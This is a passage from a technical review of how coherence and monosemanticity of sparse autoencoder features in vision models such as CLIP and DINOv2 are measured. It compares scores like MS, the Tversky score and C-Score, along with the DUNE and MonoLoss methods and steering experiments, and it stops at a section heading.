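Real encoders represent colour, so the effect should be weaker in practice. But in most of the models that Igali and Shamoi tested, including CLIP and DINOv2, the similarities between colours only loosely matched how people name them. If sharing a colour added 0.1 to the similarity of two photographs, the orange unit would still score only 0.2. However, it is an inference that colour features score low, because none of these studies calculates MS for a feature known to represent colour alone.

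An experiment by Pach and colleagues provides some indirect evidence that MS is higher for narrower concepts. They trained a Matryoshka SAE, which has to reconstruct activations from its first few latents alone and then from progressively larger groups, so the first latents tend to learn broad concepts. They used photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, which is organised by biological classification. The average MS rose from 0.06 in the first group of latents to 0.24 in the last, and the species that activated each latent tended to be more closely related in the later groups. A latent for all birds has one meaning, but the photographs that activate it vary more than those that activate a latent for owls. Colour latents have the same disadvantage, because orange things, for example, vary even more than birds do.

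A direct test would be easy, because MS only needs a list of activations, and these don't have to come from a model. Researchers could set each photograph's activation to its share of orange pixels and calculate the score with several encoders, then do the same for pumpkins and for a deliberate mixture of phones and rulers. If the orange list scored below the mixture, MS would be a poor way to compare colour features with object features.

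### Similarity without a separate encoder

The Tversky Monosemanticity Score, introduced in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, needs no reference encoder. It describes each image by the set of latents that are active on it, where a latent counts as active if it exceeds its average activation on the training images. The similarity of two images with sets A and B is

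similarity = |A ∩ B| ÷ (|A ∩ B| + α|A \ B| + β|B \ A|)

Vertical bars denote the number of latents in a set, A ∩ B contains the latents active on both images, and A \ B contains those active only on the first. The paper sets α and β to 1, which makes the formula equal to intersection over union. A latent's score is the average similarity over up to 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of images on which it is active.

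Suppose two photographs of pumpkins both activate latents for orange, ribs and pumpkin. One also activates a latent for grass, and the other a latent for porch. Three of the five latents active in either photograph are active in both, so their similarity is 0.6. A photograph of a goldfish might activate orange, fish, scales and water, and one of a traffic cone might activate orange, cone, stripes and road. These two share only one of seven latents, so their similarity is 0.14.

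This example suggests that the Tversky score may be even less suitable for colour than MS. An orange latent that fires on every kind of orange thing appears alongside many different latents, so it scores lower than one that fires only on orange pumpkins. The paper's illustration is a latent for bird wings, which should score well because wings usually appear with beaks and feathers. The score is therefore higher for concepts that have a consistent context, which a colour independent of objects lacks. The paper does not test pure colour features, so this too is an inference.

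The Tversky score avoids the inflation that some reference encoders cause in MS. In the paper's tests, MS was highest with CLIP as the encoder, lower with BLIP2, whose embeddings have an average similarity of 0.33, and lowest with DINOv3, where the average is 0.07. For each model, the paper also calculated the correlation between the two scores across the latents of 18 SAEs, using that model as the encoder for MS. The correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 for DINOv3, from 0.62 to 0.82 for BLIP2 and from 0.22 to 0.90 for CLIP. For some CLIP SAEs, researchers would therefore get quite different lists of the most coherent latents depending on which score they used.

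The researchers also tested whether either score predicts the effect of removing latents. For each SAE, they trained a linear classifier to recognise object classes from the latents, then set the latents most important for a class to zero. SAEs with higher average scores generally lost more accuracy on that class, as expected if they concentrate each class in a few latents. With four latents removed, the correlation between average score and accuracy loss for CLIP was 0.86 for the Tversky score and 0.65 for MS. For DINOv3, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.89. These results compare whole SAEs and use object classes as targets, so they do not validate the scores of individual latents or of colour features.

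Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, avoid a separate encoder in another way, by taking the embeddings from the model under study. Their C-Score uses the same weighted average as MS, but only over the 100 images that activate a unit most. For each image, they use the activation vector at the position where the unit responds most strongly. This could help a colour feature, because it compares the orange parts of a goldfish and a traffic cone rather than the whole photographs. But if the model represents two things as similar for reasons that people cannot recognise, the C-Score will still count a feature that responds to both as coherent.

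### The largest share that one meaning explains

Another approach is to look for the best single explanation of a unit's examples and count how many it covers. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, calculate

score = (examples in the largest coherent group) ÷ (all examples)

If seven of ten examples show wristwatches and the other three have nothing in common with them, the score is 0.7. For image models, the researchers tested ten randomly chosen latents from each SAE at each layer or step of image generation. They judged each latent's group of up to ten examples by hand. They drew the examples at random from everything that activated the latent, so weak responses were as likely to be chosen as strong ones.

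The score is easier to interpret than an average similarity, but it depends on what counts as a coherent group. Hu and colleagues do not group image regions on the basis of similar colour or simple texture alone. They accept a visual attribute if it has a stable meaning that people can interpret, which leaves the status of orange unclear. The rule makes a large difference for the orange unit from the earlier comparison:

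| Unit | MS | Largest share, colour not accepted | Largest share, colour accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pumpkins | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Five phones and five rulers | 0.37 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ten different orange things | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The orange unit's score goes from the lowest possible to the highest, although its behaviour does not change. A strict rule is partly justified because almost any ten image regions will share some vague visual property. But a researcher who uses this rule cannot conclude that colour features are less coherent than object features, because that conclusion is built into the rule.

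Hu and colleagues illustrate one coherent latent with several patches from the same region of a single image. Such patches probably share their colour, texture, lighting and object, so they can't show which of these the latent represents. Examples from different images would be more informative.

Hu and colleagues use the coherence score to test stability, a measure that needs no judge. Stability reflects how distinguishable an SAE's directions are, given how many latents are active at once. Across ten combinations of image generator and SAE type, the correlation between stability and the coherence score was 0.95. Because there were only ten combinations and the coherence score may exclude colour, this is better evidence about types of SAE than about particular latents.

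### Vision-language models as judges

Human judges are slow, so researchers increasingly use vision-language models, which accept both images and text. Bağcı and colleagues showed three such models pairs of grids, each containing the nine images that most strongly activated a unit, and used the majority answer on which grid was more coherent. They also presented each pair in the opposite order to reduce any effect of order on the answers.

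Their prompt defines a coherent unit as one that captures "a single, nameable concept", and it lists colour, texture and material as acceptable concepts alongside object categories. This is nearly the opposite of the rule Hu and colleagues use, and closer to the instructions Dravid and colleagues gave GPT-5.4. A unit for the colour orange should count as coherent. But the judge has to choose between two units, and it may still pick one for pumpkins over one for orange, because photographs of pumpkins usually share a colour, a shape and a texture as well as a category.

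Bağcı and colleagues also used SIM@1, which tests whether a single concept predicts a unit's responses. They choose the concept that best explains the unit on one set of images. On new images, a separate model estimates how strongly that concept is present, and SIM@1 is the correlation between the predictions based on those estimates and the unit's activations. This is a stricter test than looking for a common property in the images that activate the unit most, because a concept that fits all of those may still predict the unit's other responses badly. The result depends on how well the separate model recognises the concept and on whether the candidate concepts include colours.

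They applied all three measures to twelve sets of units from DINOv2. One set consisted of the original neurons, and the others came from different ways of breaking up the model's activations. PCA and Semi-NMF are older methods that describe activation vectors as sums of components, while DUNE splits each neuron into several units. The figures are ranks, with 1 the most coherent:

| Source of units | Vision-language models | C-Score | SIM@1 |
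|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-NMF | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| DUNE | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| PCA | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 7 | 3 | 4 |

Semi-NMF's first place is unlikely to be an accident, since its units won 78% of their comparisons and DUNE's, in second place, won 67%. The difference between PCA (54%) and the Matryoshka SAE (49%) is less important. The three measures may disagree partly because they use different numbers of images. The vision-language models saw nine images per unit, the C-Score uses 100, and SIM@1 uses a whole test set. A unit with a few closely matching images at the top and a mixture below them would therefore score best with the vision-language models. A claim that one set of units is more coherent than another is more convincing if all three measures support it, as they do for DUNE over PCA.

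### An audit of automated measures

Mencattini and colleagues used their theory of rate, distortion and polysemanticity to derive a test for choosing between measures that disagree. They compared pairs of SAEs in which the first was better than the second on at least one of rate and distortion and no worse on the other. Under their monotonicity theorem, tighter limits on rate and distortion can never allow a purer SAE, so they expect a faithful measure to rate the first SAE as at least as polysemantic as the second.

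The violation rate is the share of pairs for which a measure gives the opposite result. It is 0 for a perfect measure and 0.5 for random scores. Mencattini and colleagues also calculated a rank correlation across all the SAEs, which should be close to 1 for a faithful measure and close to 0 for a random one. They applied both tests to nine measures from an existing benchmark, using SAEs trained on Google's language model Gemma. These are the highest and lowest violation rates for SAEs with a fixed quota of active latents:

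| Measure | Violation rate | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretation | 0.89 | −0.68 |
| Unlearning | 0.76 | −0.54 |
| Splitting | 0.44 | +0.21 |
| Sparse probing | 0.35 | +0.19 |

In automated interpretation, a language model describes what a latent responds to, then uses the description to predict where the latent will fire. This was the most resource-intensive of the nine measures, and its scores moved most strongly against the predicted direction. Sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can identify a known concept, had the lowest violation rate, but even it agreed only weakly with the theory.

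Automated interpretation's violation rate of 0.89 does not necessarily mean the method is wrong. SAEs with better reconstruction or fewer active latents usually had latents that scored as easier to describe, and those scores could be correct. The theorem concerns the purest SAE possible within each set of limits, but the audit uses SAEs that researchers trained for reconstruction and sparsity, which may be far from the purest.

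SAEs of different widths illustrate the problem. Pach and colleagues trained two SAEs on the last layer of CLIP, one with as many latents as neurons and another with four times as many. Both had an average of 19.9 active latents per image, but the wider one reconstructed 77.1% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70.1% for the narrower one. The audit's logic implies that a faithful measure should score the wider SAE as at least as polysemantic. Yet Chanin and colleagues found that wider SAEs mix correlated features less, so a measure could correctly score the wider SAE as less polysemantic and the audit would still count this as a violation.

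Mencattini and colleagues present the audit as evidence that current measures fit the theory badly, not as a measurement of interpretability itself. The audit covers only language-model SAEs and includes neither MS nor the Tversky score. Researchers could test the measures for vision more directly by building artificial activation vectors from known colours, textures and objects that occur together at realistic rates, training SAEs on them, and checking whether each measure ranks the latents in the same order as their true polysemanticity.

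## How much more coherent are learned features than polysemantic neurons?

SAE latents score higher than the neurons that the SAE decomposes on most measures of coherence, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the measure. The largest gap comes from the CLIP experiments in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, where the best neurons scored 0.01 and the best latents scored 1.00. When comparisons use only each unit's strongest responses, the gap is much smaller, and latents from some types of SAE score lower than the neurons.

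### Latents and neurons in CLIP

Pach and colleagues ran ImageNet photographs through CLIP and trained SAEs after layers 11, 17, 22 and 23, and after the final projection. At each point they trained a Matryoshka SAE and a BatchTopK SAE, which has the same quota of active latents but no nested groups. They used six widths, from one to 64 times the number of neurons. They calculated the MonoSemanticity score (MS) of every latent and neuron, with DINOv2 as the reference encoder.

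The best neuron scored 0.01 at every point. When the SAE had as many latents as the layer had neurons, the best latent scored 0.57 to 0.73 with BatchTopK and 0.82 to 0.86 with Matryoshka. At 64 times that width, the best latent scored 1.00 with both designs. The averages are much lower, as the Matryoshka results show:

| Point in CLIP | Neurons | Latents, same width | Latents, 4 times | Latents, 64 times |
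|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 11 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Layer 17 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Layer 22 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Layer 23 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Final projection | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

After the final projection, about 90% of the latents in the same-width Matryoshka SAE scored higher than the neurons. Same-width SAEs have only as many latents as the layer has neurons, so extra latents cannot explain their higher scores. Pach and colleagues conclude that limiting the number of active latents is enough to separate concepts better.

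After the final projection, scores rose overall as the SAEs widened to four times the original width, then fell. The widest SAE still had more high-scoring latents than the narrower SAEs, but it also had many more low-scoring latents. In an SAE 16 times as wide as the layer, only about 16,000 of 75 million pairs of latents shared any of their 16 top-activating images, so the high scores do not come from many copies of a few clean latents.

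Pach and colleagues also varied the quota of active latents in SAEs placed after the final projection. The paper says these SAEs are 16 times the original width, but the figures for a quota of 20 match its results for the SAE of the original width.

| Active latents per image | Variation reconstructed | Average MS | Best MS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 | 0.79 |
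| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 | 0.69 |

A lower quota gives more coherent latents but a worse reconstruction. The SAE with a quota of one has the highest average score, but it mostly sorts photographs into groups. A typical photograph of an orange pumpkin cannot activate one latent for its colour and another for its category, so this SAE is the least able to represent colour and object separately.

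### How much of the gap comes from the score?

The best units are a poor guide to typical ones, especially when one group is much larger than the other. In most of the layers, the widest SAEs have 65,536 latents, compared with 1,024 neurons, so their best latent is the best of 64 times as many units.

A latent can also score 1.00 by firing on very few images. If it fires on only two test images, its score is the similarity of that pair, which is close to 1 for near-duplicates. The lowest scores suggest that some latents are almost this selective. The average pairwise similarity of n vectors cannot be lower than −1/(n − 1), which is −1 for two vectors and about −0.001 for a thousand. One latent in the widest Matryoshka SAE scored −0.14, so if it responds equally to every image that activates it, it fires on at most eight of the 50,000 test images. An equally selective latent would score close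 to 1 if its eight images were near-duplicates.

Neurons' weak responses pull their scores towards the average similarity of the whole collection, so the size of the gap between neurons and SAE latents depends on the reference encoder. After the final projection, the average latent in the SAE with four times the original width scored 17 times as high as the average neuron with DINOv2 as the reference encoder (0.23 versus 0.0135), but only 1.3 times as high with CLIP (0.62 versus 0.48). The results are more similar when the gap is measured against the variation among the latents: 1.1 standard deviations with DINOv2 and 1.3 with CLIP.

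SigLIP's latents are also more coherent than its neurons, though only slightly before the last layer. With CLIP as the judge, the neurons averaged 0.48, while the latents averaged 0.50 to 0.54 in the earlier layers and 0.58 to 0.62 in the last.

Pach and colleagues do not compare the latents with random directions or rotated neurons. Rotating the neurons in the residual stream would probably change little, because the axes there are not special. A more demanding baseline would set all but each neuron's strongest responses to zero, so that it fired on as few images as a typical latent.

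Bağcı and colleagues come close to this in DINOv2, because their C-Score uses only each unit's 100 top-activating images. The table also gives SIM@1 (how well one concept predicts a unit's responses to new images) and the share of comparisons won, as judged by vision-language models. The Archetypal SAE is designed to learn similar latents each time it is trained.

| Units | C-Score | SIM@1 | Comparisons won | Variation reconstructed |
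|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 43% | 100% |
| Simplest SAE (ReLU) | 19.3 | 10.8 | 35% | 48% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 22.6 | 8.1 | 27% | 99.97% |
| TopK SAE | 47.6 | 26.7 | 47% | 89% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 52.1 | 30.2 | 49% | 89% |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.6 | 33.0 | 56% | 85% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 67% | 100% |

The Matryoshka SAE's latents have a C-Score 1.4 times that of the neurons but win only slightly more comparisons than the neurons do. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs have lower C-Scores than the neurons and win fewer comparisons. The JumpReLU SAE reconstructs the activations almost perfectly, so it probably keeps many latents active at once, which would make them less selective. These results come from a different model, so they do not directly correct the CLIP figures, but they suggest that much of the very large gap in CLIP comes from counting weak responses.

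A feature's label should explain its weak responses as well as its strong ones. On SIM@1, which takes weak responses into account, the Matryoshka SAE scores almost three times as high as the neurons. Its latents are therefore considerably more predictable from a single concept, even though their top-activating images look only somewhat more coherent.

### DUNE: splitting a neuron by its causes

DUNE, short for "disentangling units with no error", divides existing neurons into subunits instead of learning a new set of directions. It works on one neuron at a time:

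1. It collects the patches on which the neuron responds most strongly.
2. For each patch, it multiplies the activation of every neuron in the preceding layer by the weight that connects it to the neuron. The products are the inputs' contributions to the response.
3. It groups patches with similar patterns of contributions, using a clustering algorithm that also chooses the number of groups.
4. It creates one subunit for each group and divides the neuron's weights among them. If an input matters much more to some groups than to others, their subunits receive its weight. Otherwise, all the subunits receive equal shares.

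Suppose a phone-and-ruler neuron has three inputs: screens with a weight of 1, printed markings with a weight of 1, and straight edges with a weight of 0.6. A phone activates these inputs at 0.9, 0 and 0.5, and a ruler activates them at 0, 0.8 and 0.5. DUNE would give the weight for screens to one subunit and the weight for markings to the other, and divide the weight for edges equally:

| | Original neuron | Phone subunit | Ruler subunit |
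|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 1.2 | 1.05 | 0.15 |
| Ruler | 1.1 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

The subunits always add up to the original neuron, so the model's output stays the same. By contrast, replacing DINOv2's activations with the Matryoshka SAE's reconstruction lowers its ImageNet accuracy from 84.3% to 82.1%.

Having more units does not explain DUNE's higher coherence. When Bağcı and colleagues divided each neuron's weights into random groups, the resulting units did substantially worse on all three measures. On a vision transformer trained with ImageNet labels, DUNE's subunits won 79% of their comparisons, against 53% for the Matryoshka SAE and 40% for the neurons.

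DUNE also provides evidence about whether a neuron is a mixture. If phones and rulers activated the neuron only through straight edges, their contributions would look alike, and DUNE would probably leave the neuron whole. In one run on DINOv2, it split 673 of the layer's 768 neurons. But a split does not prove that a neuron had several meanings. A neuron for orange might receive one input from fruit and another from painted metal, and DUNE could divide it into "orange fruit" and "orange metal". The subunits would probably score higher than the original neuron because their images are more alike, even though the original had a single meaning.

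The subunits are also less convenient than SAE latents. Their activations are dense and can be negative, so DUNE does not reduce a patch to a short list of active features. DUNE also treats each neuron separately, so it can produce many subunits for the same concept.

### MonoLoss: training on the score

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues use MS as part of the training objective:

loss = ordinary SAE loss + λ(1 − average MS)

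They calculated the average on each batch of 2,048 images, leaving out latents that fired on fewer than two of them. The constant λ sets how much coherence counts relative to the ordinary loss. They trained four types of SAE on CLIP, SigLIP2 and a vision transformer trained with labels, each with and without the extra term, which they call MonoLoss.

MonoLoss raised the average MS in nearly every case. For a BatchTopK SAE on CLIP, the average rose from 0.36 to 0.51 on one set of photographs, while the share of variation reconstructed fell by less than one percentage point. The transformer trained with labels improved the most, from 0.25 to 0.65 on ImageNet, but its reconstruction also worsened the most.

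MonoLoss optimises MS directly, so class purity (the share of a latent's activating images that come from their most common class) is better evidence than MS. Class purity rose for all twelve combinations of model and SAE type, so MonoLoss changed more than the score. With BatchTopK, purity rose from 0.14 to 0.46 on CLIP, from 0.23 to 0.33 on SigLIP2 and from 0.15 to 0.72 on the transformer trained with labels.

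The change could be a narrowing of the latents, however. Suppose a latent fires equally on five pumpkins and five other orange things, all of different kinds. If the reference encoder assigns a similarity of 0.7 to two pumpkins and 0.1 to any other pair, the latent's score is

MS = (10 × 0.7 + 35 × 0.1)/45 ≈ 0.23

If the latent stops firing on everything except pumpkins, its score rises to 0.7 and its class purity rises from 0.5 to 1. MonoLoss would reward this change, even though the change turns a latent for the colour orange into one for pumpkins. Purity also penalises broad object categories. ImageNet has more than a hundred classes of dog, so a latent that fired equally on all of them would have a purity below 0.01.

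Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues report several signs of narrowing. With the strongest MonoLoss setting on SigLIP2, the MS of nearly 40% of latents dropped to zero. The purity figures cover only active latents, so any that stopped firing would not lower them. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned ResNet-50 on small photographs from ten classes, with and without MonoLoss, and compared neurons with the same MS rank in the two versions. The neuron from the version trained without MonoLoss fired on 2,837 images of various classes, while the neuron from the other version fired on 73 images, which showed horses. When they applied MonoLoss directly to the network's existing last layer, it overfitted to a fixed subset of images that kept the score high, so they added a new layer and applied MonoLoss there.

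The example images suggest that some latents became more coherent without changing their subject. Without MonoLoss, a polar-bear latent also fired weakly on sports and food. Its counterpart with MonoLoss responded mostly to bears at every level of activation. Other examples are less informative because they compare different concepts, such as a latent for surgeons without MonoLoss and one for cats with it.

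The DUNE experiments show that a gain on one score may not carry over to others. Bağcı and colleagues built alternative units by clustering DINOv2's activation vectors and using the centre of each cluster as a direction. These units outscored DUNE on C-Score, which favours them because it compares images in the same activation space. But DUNE ranked higher with the vision-language models and did much better on SIM@1. Researchers can still use a score they have optimised to check that training worked. To show that the units have clearer meanings, they need a measure that was not used in training, such as human judgements, a different encoder or a test on new images. That measure should also count colour and texture as meanings, or it may repeat the bias of the original score.

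### Training groups of neurons separately

In *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) attach a new three-layer network to CLIP and train it without a sparsity penalty. They divide its neurons into groups that share no weights and assign each group to one broad category of image.

Each training input is the sum of two CLIP embeddings. The two images come from the same category in a positive pair and from different categories in a negative pair. Each layer learns to give positive pairs a high average squared activation and negative pairs a low one. No error signal passes between layers, as it would in ordinary training. The idea is that a group that handles only dogs, for example, should learn what distinguishes some dogs from others. Unlike SAEs, the method requires category labels.

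Tang and colleagues ranked neurons by the average CLIP similarity of their 20 top-activating images and evaluated the most consistent ones in each layer. A language model described the images, then proposed one explanation for each neuron. Two models rated whether the explanation fitted each image description. Across 430 neurons, the explanation fitted an average of 82.9% of the images in the first model's ratings and 82.4% in the second's. The two models' ratings matched for 91% of the images.

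These ratings do not show that the neurons are more coherent than SAE latents or CLIP's own neurons, because neither went through the same test. The selection also favoured neurons that were already consistent, so the mean is weak evidence about a typical one. The judges saw only descriptions of images that had activated the neuron strongly, mostly the same ones the explanation came from. A vague explanation such as "an object on a plain background" could therefore score well even if it also fitted thousands of images that do not activate the neuron.

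Tang and colleagues see a progression towards more abstract concepts in their examples, though a few chosen neurons are not enough to establish one. A neuron in the first layer responds to eggnog, while one in the second responds to chains, knots, padlocks, necklaces and hooks, which share a fastening function. A neuron in the third layer responds to images with water in the background, whatever is in front of it.

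### Are more distinguishable latents more coherent?

Hu and colleagues score a latent's coherence as the largest share of its examples that one meaning explains. This score tends to be higher in more stable SAEs. Stability is based on a condition for uniqueness. An activation vector has only one description in terms of k active latents if every pair of latent directions has an overlap below 1/(2k − 1), which is 0.053 for k = 10 and 0.010 for k = 50. Overlap is cosine similarity adjusted for the geometry of the whole set of latents.

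Real SAEs rarely meet this condition for every pair of latents and every input, so Hu and colleagues define stability as the largest share for which it holds. An SAE with a stability of 0.9 meets the condition after excluding the 10% of pairs with the most overlap and the 10% of inputs with the most active latents. Stability here does not mean that repeated training produces the same latents.

Across 40 combinations of dataset, model and SAE type, the rank correlation between stability and coherence was 0.71. Thirty of the combinations involve language models, and the other ten are the image-generator SAEs, for which the correlation was 0.95. Within individual models, the correlation ranged from 0.37 to 0.93. Only ten latents were scored at each layer or step, so the weaker correlations may partly reflect noise.

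Sparsity may explain some of this relationship. The number of active latents is part of the definition of stability, and in the CLIP results, SAEs with fewer active latents have higher MS. SAEs with a fixed quota of 50 active latents need very small overlaps to be stable, and most had a stability of only about 0.4 to 0.5. Hu and colleagues' design, which lets the number of active latents vary, exceeded 0.98 in every setting. To separate the effect of sparsity from that of overlap, one would have to compare SAEs with the same number of active latents but different amounts of overlap.

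Hu and colleagues also found that neurons in three language models had lower stability than SAE latents. This fits the idea that neurons are less monosemantic, but the 40 combinations don't test that idea because they include only SAEs. The theory also allows exceptions, since a latent can be easy to distinguish from all the others and still match no concept that people recognise.

SAEs that learn similar latents in each training run do not necessarily learn more coherent ones. Bağcı and colleagues trained each type of SAE on DINOv2 three times and matched the latents across runs. The average similarity was 81% for the TopK SAEs and 51% for the Matryoshka SAEs, although the Matryoshka latents were more coherent on all three measures.

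### Do colour and texture features benefit as much?

None of these studies reports separate results for colour, texture and object features. The closest available evidence is a comparison between layers, because colour and texture features are more common early in a model and object features later. In CLIP, the average latent in the same-width Matryoshka SAE scored 0.05 at layer 11 and 0.16 after the final projection, while the neurons stayed at about 0.01. With CLIP as the reference encoder, the latents scored 0.54 and 0.59, compared with 0.48 for the neurons. The latents' advantage was therefore smaller at the earlier layer with both reference encoders.

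One possible reason is that SAEs separate colours and textures less cleanly than objects, which would make sense if colours and textures often occur with particular objects. But MS may also underrate pure colour features. Layer 11 is about halfway through CLIP, so its latents probably represent a mixture of visual properties and objects, and we can't tell from the averages which of them score poorly. Its best latents are as coherent as the best in later layers, scoring 0.84 or higher in the Matryoshka SAEs of every width.

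## Does a feature's label match what it does in the model?

Coherence scores describe the images that activate a unit, but not what the unit contributes to the output. An SAE latent's encoder weights determine which images activate it, while its decoder direction determines what it adds to the activation vector. Later layers may use that addition, ignore it, or use it for something that isn't apparent from the images.

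In a linear classifier, a latent's contribution to the score of a class is easy to calculate:

contribution = activation × (latent's direction · class weights)

Suppose an orange latent has an activation of 0.9 on a photograph of a robin. If the product in brackets is 0.5, the latent adds 0.45 to the score for "robin". If the product is 0, the latent adds nothing, even if its top-activating images are coherent.

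### Latents that fire everywhere except on the object

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel and colleagues used this calculation to find which of their 32,000 DINOv2 latents matter most for recognising ImageNet classes. They multiplied each latent's average activation by the match between its direction and the class weights. Because the classifier is linear, the result is also how much the class score would fall, on average, if the latent were set to zero.

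For several classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important latents fired across much of the photograph but not on the animal. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" latents. In their plain-language account, they report that a class tends to have two dominant latents, one that fires on the object and one that fires everywhere else.

Someone who saw only the activation maps would probably label such a latent "background". Fel and colleagues tested what makes it fire using RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records how the activation changes. A location's importance is the average activation over the runs in which it stays visible. With 8,000 runs per explanation, the most important region was the animal, where the latent does not fire. Removing the animal also stopped the latent from firing. Fel and colleagues summarise its meaning as "not the object,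 but the object exists".

Background patches can help because the classifier uses the average of all the patch vectors, together with the classification token. Suppose a rabbit covers 50 of an image's 256 patches. A rabbit latent with an activation of 1 on those patches averages 0.20 over the whole image. An Elsewhere latent with an activation of 0.5 on the other 206 patches averages 0.40, so it contributes twice as much if both latents' directions match the class weights equally well.

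Fel and colleagues suggest that spreading the evidence in this way helps the model when something hides part of the object. They also interpret the pattern as a kind of spatial logic in DINOv2. However, the SAE could be partly responsible. It allows an average of about eight active latents per patch, so latents for ears and fur might displace a latent for "this photograph contains a rabbit" on the rabbit itself. The gap in that latent's map would then come from the SAE's limit on active latents, not from negation in the model.

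Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found a similar mismatch in CLIP. They traced latents' activations back to the patches that caused them, and these often differed from the patches where the latents fired. One latent appeared to detect an open mouth but also needed eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" was a better label. When they inserted patches into images, the traced patches controlled the activations better than the patches with the highest activations did. An activation map for a latent that detects the colour orange could mislead in the same way, since the latent might fire on a table because a pumpkin is standing on it.

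### How steering works

Masking an image shows what activates a latent. Steering shows what the latent's direction does to the output. It has four steps:

1. Run an image through the model up to the chosen layer and encode the activation vector with the SAE.
2. Set one latent's activation to a chosen value, α.
3. Decode the latents into an edited activation vector.
4. Run the rest of the model on the edited vector and compare the output with the original.

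The SAE's reconstruction is imperfect, so decoding changes the vector even if nobody edits a latent. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, correct for this by adding the reconstruction error back. (The paper also appeared as *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*, the source of the Brazil latent.) If x is the original vector, x̂ its reconstruction, z the latent's original activation and d its direction, then

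x′ = x̂ + (α − z)d + (x − x̂) = x + (α − z)d

The edit therefore changes the vector only along one direction, d. Suppressing a latent with an activation of 0.6 subtracts 0.6d, and suppressing one that is already at zero changes nothing.

A very large α can push the vector far outside the range that the model normally produces, and the effect may then be poor evidence of the latent's ordinary role. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* avoids a fixed α by measuring how strongly one concept is present and replacing it with another at the same strength. It tests whether the model's output then matches the second concept.

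### Removing colours from birds

Stevens and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on layer 11 of a 12-layer CLIP model. They also trained a linear classifier to recognise 200 species of bird, which it did with 79.9% accuracy. They then chose a photograph, found a latent that was active on a distinctive marking, and suppressed it:

| Suppressed latent | Prediction before | Prediction after | Difference between the species |
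|---|---|---|---|
| Blue feathers | Blue jay | Clark's nutcracker | No blue plumage |
| Yellow feathers | Tropical kingbird | Gray kingbird | Grey chest instead of yellow |
| Red feathers | Purple finch | Field sparrow | No red on the head and neck |
| Black necklace | Canada warbler | Wilson's warbler | No necklace |

The new predictions fit the labels well, and three of the four tests concern colour. But these are individual examples, and the paper reports no success rate and no comparison with suppressing other active latents. The classifier can only output species names, so if the first latent represented blue jay wings rather than blue feathers, suppressing it might still have changed the prediction to the next most similar bird. Testing the same latent on other blue birds, or using a classifier that names colours, would help distinguish the two interpretations.

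Stevens and colleagues also edited DINOv2 activations and used a linear classifier to label each patch. When they suppressed a sand latent in every patch of a beach photograph, the classifier relabelled the sandy patches as "earth, ground" and "water", and the other labels stayed much the same. This is good evidence that the latent affected only the sand, but not of whether it represents a grainy texture, a pale brown colour or the material. In another photograph, suppressing a "car" latent also removed a van, so "vehicle" may be a better label.

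### Steering what LLaVA reports

LLaVA answers questions about images by passing the output of a CLIP vision encoder to a language model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues inserted a Matryoshka SAE, with 64 times as many latents as neurons, between the encoder and the language model. They set one latent to 100 at every patch, left the language model unchanged, and asked LLaVA to describe the image in one word. They then used CLIP to measure the similarity between that word and the 16 images that most activated the latent.

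| Input | Latents steered | Similarity without steering | Similarity with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One white image | 1,000 | 0.212 | 0.259 |
| 1,000 ImageNet photographs | 10 | 0.211 | 0.263 |

For comparison, the average similarity was 0.185 between images and randomly chosen class names, and 0.283 between images and their correct class names. On the white image, steering raised the score from 28% to 76% of the way from the lower average to the higher one. The paper's figure of about 22% is the increase relative to the unsteered score.

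The effect is large, but Pach and colleagues did not choose the latents at random. They steered the first 1,000 in one experiment and the first ten in the other, and the first latents of a Matryoshka SAE tend to represent broad concepts. The measure is also too coarse to check a colour label. If an orange latent's top-activating images mostly showed pumpkins, both "orange" and "pumpkin" could score highly.

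Pach and colleagues gave LLaVA a white image, asked for a short love poem, and gradually raised the value (α) of a latent whose top-activating images show pencils. The poem first took on attributes of pencils and later was only about pencils. A label based on the strongest effect would miss this progression. If α is typically low for real photographs, the latent's usual contribution might be closer to the attributes than to the object.

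Negative values had the opposite effect. As Pach and colleagues lowered a knife latent, LLaVA first described the knives in a photograph as wooden utensils and then omitted them, but still mentioned the strawberries beside them. Latents for polka dots and rainbows added related ideas to the titles of invented scientific articles. The last two examples involve pattern and colour, but Pach and colleagues did not measure whether the effects were limited to those properties.

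Latents also seem to give wider control than neurons. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* reports that at layer 11, steering latents reached more than ten times as much of the concept space as steering neurons did. This compares only how much the units can change, so a latent could still have a large effect that does not match its label.

### Labels from a blank image

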